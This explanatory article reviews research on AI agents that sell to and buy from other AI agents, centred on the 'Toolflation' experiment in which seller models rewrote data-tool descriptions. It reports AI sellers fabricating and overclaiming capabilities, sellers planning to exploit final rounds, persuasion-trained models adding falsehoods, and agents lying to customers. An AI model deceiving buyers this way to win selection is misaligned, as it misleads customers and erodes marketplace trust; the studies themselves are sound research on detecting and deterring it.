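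Sellers can also respond to shopping agents by changing their prices. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market in which assistants could cancel unwanted extras. The assistants saved users an average of $13.70 per rental day while sellers' terms stayed fixed, but only $8.70 after sellers adapted, mainly by raising daily rates.

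## AI sellers that write listings for AI buyers

Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one seller's listing while the rest of the store stayed the same. In a real marketplace, every seller can use an AI agent to do this, and the agents can keep rewriting in response to one another. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds such a market, with AI agents as both sellers and buyers. Buyers did well with four of the five models that wrote the listings, but with the fifth they did little better than choosing at random.

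### A market in which the truth is known

The goods in this market are data tools, programs that fetch information from a website. An AI agent can pay to use one to look up a product's rating, for example. Tang and colleagues took ten popular Amazon tools and ten popular Instagram tools from an online store called Apify. For each platform, they wrote 360 questions by combining 30 products or accounts with 12 fields, such as price or follower count. They ran each tool on all 30 products or accounts and recorded which fields it returned.

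The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions, while four, including a database of sellers' contact details, answered none. A buyer that picked tools at random would get answers to 28% of its questions, and one that picked the best tool for each question would get answers to 98%. For the Instagram tools, the figures are 35% and 94%.

Each tool had a seller agent that could see the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of its output. The agent could also see all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions gave it the objective of being selected more often in the next round and let it replace or keep its description. They didn't mention honesty or exaggeration.

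The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. For each question, a buyer saw the ten descriptions in random order, without vendor names, prices or usage counts, and chose one tool. The researchers checked their records to see whether that tool would have answered the question. In each of the 20 markets, all the sellers ran on the same model and one buyer agent made all the choices. The first round used the vendors' own descriptions, and the sellers could rewrite them before each of the next 19 rounds.

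Tang and colleagues count three things in each description:

- claimed fields, which the description says the tool returns
- unsupported claims, for fields missing from the output record that the seller was shown
- overclaimed fields, which the tool returned for fewer than half of the targets

Suppose a seller promises price, brand and bestseller rank, but its sample record shows only a price and a brand. In the full set of runs, the tool always returns the price, returns the brand for only nine of the 30 products, and never returns the rank. All three fields are claimed, the rank is unsupported, and the brand and rank are overclaimed. The sample gave the seller some reason to promise the brand but none to promise the rank, so unsupported claims measure the seller's honesty and overclaimed fields measure its accuracy.

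### What the sellers wrote and what buyers chose

The number of claimed fields grew in all 20 markets, a trend the researchers call "toolflation". On Amazon, the vendors' own descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaimed fields. In the last five rounds, descriptions from four of the seller models averaged between 0.9 and 1.6, and those from Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5.6. In the final round, Gemini sellers made 4.7 unsupported claims per description on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model averaged more than 0.8. Gemini 3.8 Flash also did the counting, but a second judge, Claude Opus 5, produced nearly the same figures.

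The table shows how often buyers chose the most capable tool and how often they chose one that could answer. The success ranges cover the two buyer agents.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyers' success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 63% | 88–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
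| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

The most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. These figures are averages across buyers, whose choices can differ widely. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, Claude Code chose the most capable tool 90% of the time and Codex 8%.

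With every seller model except Gemini, buyers who moved away from the best tool chose other capable tools, so they were hardly affected. Their success ended higher than it started in 11 of these 16 markets and never fell by more than seven points. AI-written descriptions often helped, because sellers replaced vague promises such as "complete data" with the names of specific fields.

The Gemini sellers copied the wording and field lists of the most popular tools. In one Amazon round, six descriptions began with the same sentence. Buyers then chose the first tool listed 61–79% of the time. Because the order was random, this amounted to a random choice. Average success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Tools that could answer almost nothing got between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices.

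One of these was the database of sellers' contact details. Claude Code never chose it while its Gemini seller described it as a seller database. In round four, the seller began describing it as a tool for product data, and Claude Code then chose it up to 53 times a round. The seller went back to the seller-database description twice, and each time Claude Code stopped choosing the tool until the seller copied the product tools again. With the other four seller models, the tool had an honest description and no customers at the end of the experiment.

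### Why the descriptions stop being informative

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when the speaker can make them freely and the listener can't check them. In an invented example, every seller wants to be chosen, whatever its tool can do. Two of the ten tools return a product's bestseller rank, and a buyer that needs the rank picks at random among the tools whose sellers claim to provide it.

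| Sellers that claim the field | Buyer's chance of getting it | Each claiming seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |

A seller whose tool can't return the rank gets no customers if it admits this. If it claims that the tool can, the buyer chooses it a third of the time when only the two honest sellers also make the claim, and a tenth of the time when all the others do. It therefore does best by making the claim, whatever the others do. In equilibrium all ten sellers make the claim, and the buyer might as well ignore it. The buyer then chooses each of the two good tools a tenth of the time instead of half, no more often than the other tools. "The Market for 'Lemons'", George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars, describes a similar problem.

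All five models had the same incentive, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to this outcome. The market's rules didn't prevent the others from inflating their listings, so buyers depended on the sellers' restraint. Tang and colleagues never mixed seller models in one market, so the experiment can't show how many inflated listings it would take to mislead buyers. In the example, three false claims are enough to cut the buyer's success to 40%.

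The wording of the sellers' instructions made a large difference for Gemini. In shorter Amazon markets with Claude Code as the buyer, the researchers told sellers to describe only what their tools return. Gemini's unsupported claims fell from 3.9 to 0.8 per description, and buyers' success rose from 41% to 94%. When they instead told sellers that revenue depended entirely on being selected, unsupported claims rose to 5.4 and success fell to 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed in either case.

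Telling AI sellers to be honest doesn't always stop them from fabricating. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) studied merchant agents that were explicitly told to outdo their rivals when writing product listings. Even when the instructions also required honesty, their fabrication rates were 63–80%. The agents were older models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini.

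### Models trained to win customers

The sellers in Tang and colleagues' markets could react to the previous round, but the models didn't change. A vendor could go further and train a model on what sells. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and an audience of 20 simulated people picked the ones they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners and, in one version of the method, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

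This table shows the results for the version that used comments. The second column shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one, where 50% means no improvement. The last two columns show the percentage of texts that an AI judge flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (elections and social media).

| Model and task | Won against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
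|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But most of the increases were small. For Llama, training added about one misleading pitch per 300. The pattern was also weaker with a second simulated audience, where misrepresentation in sales still rose but election disinformation was unchanged on average.

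The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. A vendor selling to AI agents could match training to use even more closely by training against the same model its customers use to shop.

### Reputation, deposits and prices

Tang and colleagues hid reputations and kept prices equal so that only the descriptions could affect buyers' choices. Buyers also carried nothing over from earlier questions, so they couldn't avoid a tool that had worked poorly before. Real marketplaces have more ways to expose or punish a false claim, and other researchers have tested several of them with AI agents.

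Yang and colleagues designed a reputation penalty based only on customer complaints. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the penalty ignores complaints up to a threshold. It is

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* the threshold, *r* the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and *λ* set the strength. In their simulation, *τ* was about 7.5% and *λ* about 3.6. A seller with a complaint rate of 5% pays nothing. One with 17.5% pays for the extra ten points, and pays 4.6 times as much if its reputation is perfect than if it is zero. The higher penalty makes up for the fact that customers scrutinize trusted sellers less.

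Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no threshold. The penalty reduced dishonest sellers' sales, but by itself it hardly changed what they wrote. They became much more honest only when a fall in their score also triggered a note to reconsider their recent behavior. Complaints should work fairly well for data tools, since a buyer can see at once that a field is missing, but less well for a claim such as "organic", which few customers can check.

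A seller that is about to leave has little reason to protect its reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) found that every GPT-4o seller in a market with only customer ratings planned to take advantage of the final rounds. Sellers made $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. The study then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they would lose if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. If buyers successfully challenge a share *q* of false claims, lying with a deposit earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average, so honesty earns more when *q* is above a quarter.

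Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run when deposits were available, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. A deposit makes a claim informative because it costs an honest seller nothing in the end. But when the researchers added messages about a price war, deceptive sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deposits also require a reliable way to decide whether a claim was false.

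Repeated dealings don't guarantee honesty either. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied AI agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. They classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The odds of a reply being misaligned were 1.65 times as high when the email it answered was misaligned. Most of these agents were rivals, however, so the result is weaker evidence of how a seller treats a regular customer.

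Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied customers directly in a market where GPT-5.1 agents bought and sold expert services. Customers didn't know whether they needed a major treatment, which cost the expert 6 to provide, or a minor one, which cost 2. When customers can see which treatment they received, they can tell from the prices whether an expert has a reason to cheat. An expert that charges 7 for the major treatment and 3 for the minor one makes a profit of 1 either way, while one that charges 9 and 3 makes more by recommending the major treatment.

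But the AI customers focused on low prices rather than these margins, and fraud continued over 16 rounds. Letting customers recognize experts they had used before had small and mixed effects. A liability rule that required experts to solve the customer's problem restored trade in one-round markets, although experts could still overcharge.

### Checking claims by running the tools

A buyer could also try a tool before relying on it. If two of ten tools return a given field but all ten sellers claim theirs do, a buyer that tries three tools at random has a 53% chance of finding one that works, compared with 20% for a single try. But it would have to pay for each attempt, and every other buyer would have to repeat the search.

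A marketplace can do this testing once for everyone. Tang and colleagues suggest that stores show, next to each tool's description, a record of the fields it actually returns. Their 600 runs, covering all 20 tools, cost $8.94. They didn't test whether such records would have helped buyers in the Gemini markets, but a buyer that used them could ignore the sellers' claims. Vendors might tune their tools to do well on the test products, so a store would need to keep changing those products and retest tools when they change.

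How the store presents the results also affects which tool an agent chooses. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave AI agents pairs of tools in which one had a numerical limit too low for the task, such as a 5 MB maximum for a 300 MB file. GPT-5.4 nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time when the descriptions were in prose that praised the weaker one, and 88% of the time when the same limits appeared as separate fields without the praise. A warning in the buyer's instructions that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of five models. The limits in these tests were accurate, and separate fields won't help much if sellers can enter false ones.

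Checking a product by running it works well for data tools because each run gives a clear result within seconds or minutes. A store can't test that quickly whether a washing machine will last ten years, so it would still have to rely on complaints or deposits.

### Testing models before they become sellers

Tang and colleagues also want developers to test how honest a model is toward third parties before anyone uses it as a seller. The test would give the model accurate information about a product and a reason to overstate it, without telling it whether to be honest. The model's score would depend on how many of its claims contradict that information.

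Their experiment gives some support for this idea. The same instructions produced very different behavior in different models, and unsupported claims were an early warning sign. In all four Gemini markets, these claims rose above the highest level seen with any other model within three rewrites. This happened no later than the round in which buyers' success first fell.

Existing honesty tests may not predict how models behave as sellers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces one of the most similar tests, KnownLieBench, in which a customer service agent has a business reason to deny a customer something they are owed. The test first confirms that the model knows what the customer is owed. GPT-5.5 never lied, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in about 38% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 53%. In Tang and colleagues' markets, however,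 the DeepSeek sellers stayed close to their evidence and the Gemini sellers did not. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different versions of these models. Still, a model might treat a customer in a conversation differently from a stranger who will read its listing.

A good score would not guarantee honest listings. The vendor writes the seller's instructions, and one sentence about revenue made the Gemini sellers less honest, so a test would have to include that kind of pressure. It would also need several rounds of competition, because sellers copied one another. A vendor could also retrain an open model after it had passed, as El and Zou did. The count can also miss vague promises, because the judge ignored phrases such as "all fields". With Gemini sellers on Instagram, the share of descriptions with such promises rose from 30% to 48%.

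Sellers can also mislead buyers by accident. Each seller in the experiment saw only one output record, so it could promise a field that its tool rarely returned. Showing sellers more runs might reduce these errors, but it wouldn't stop the best tool from losing share. On Amazon with DeepSeek sellers, that tool's share fell to 21% even though the sellers made few unsupported claims.

Vendors with weak products have little reason to want an honest seller. The contact database had no customers while its seller described it accurately, and dozens per round when the seller described it inaccurately. A marketplace has more reason to require the test, because it loses business if buyers stop trusting its listings. It can compare the claims of any seller, human or AI, with what the tool returns.
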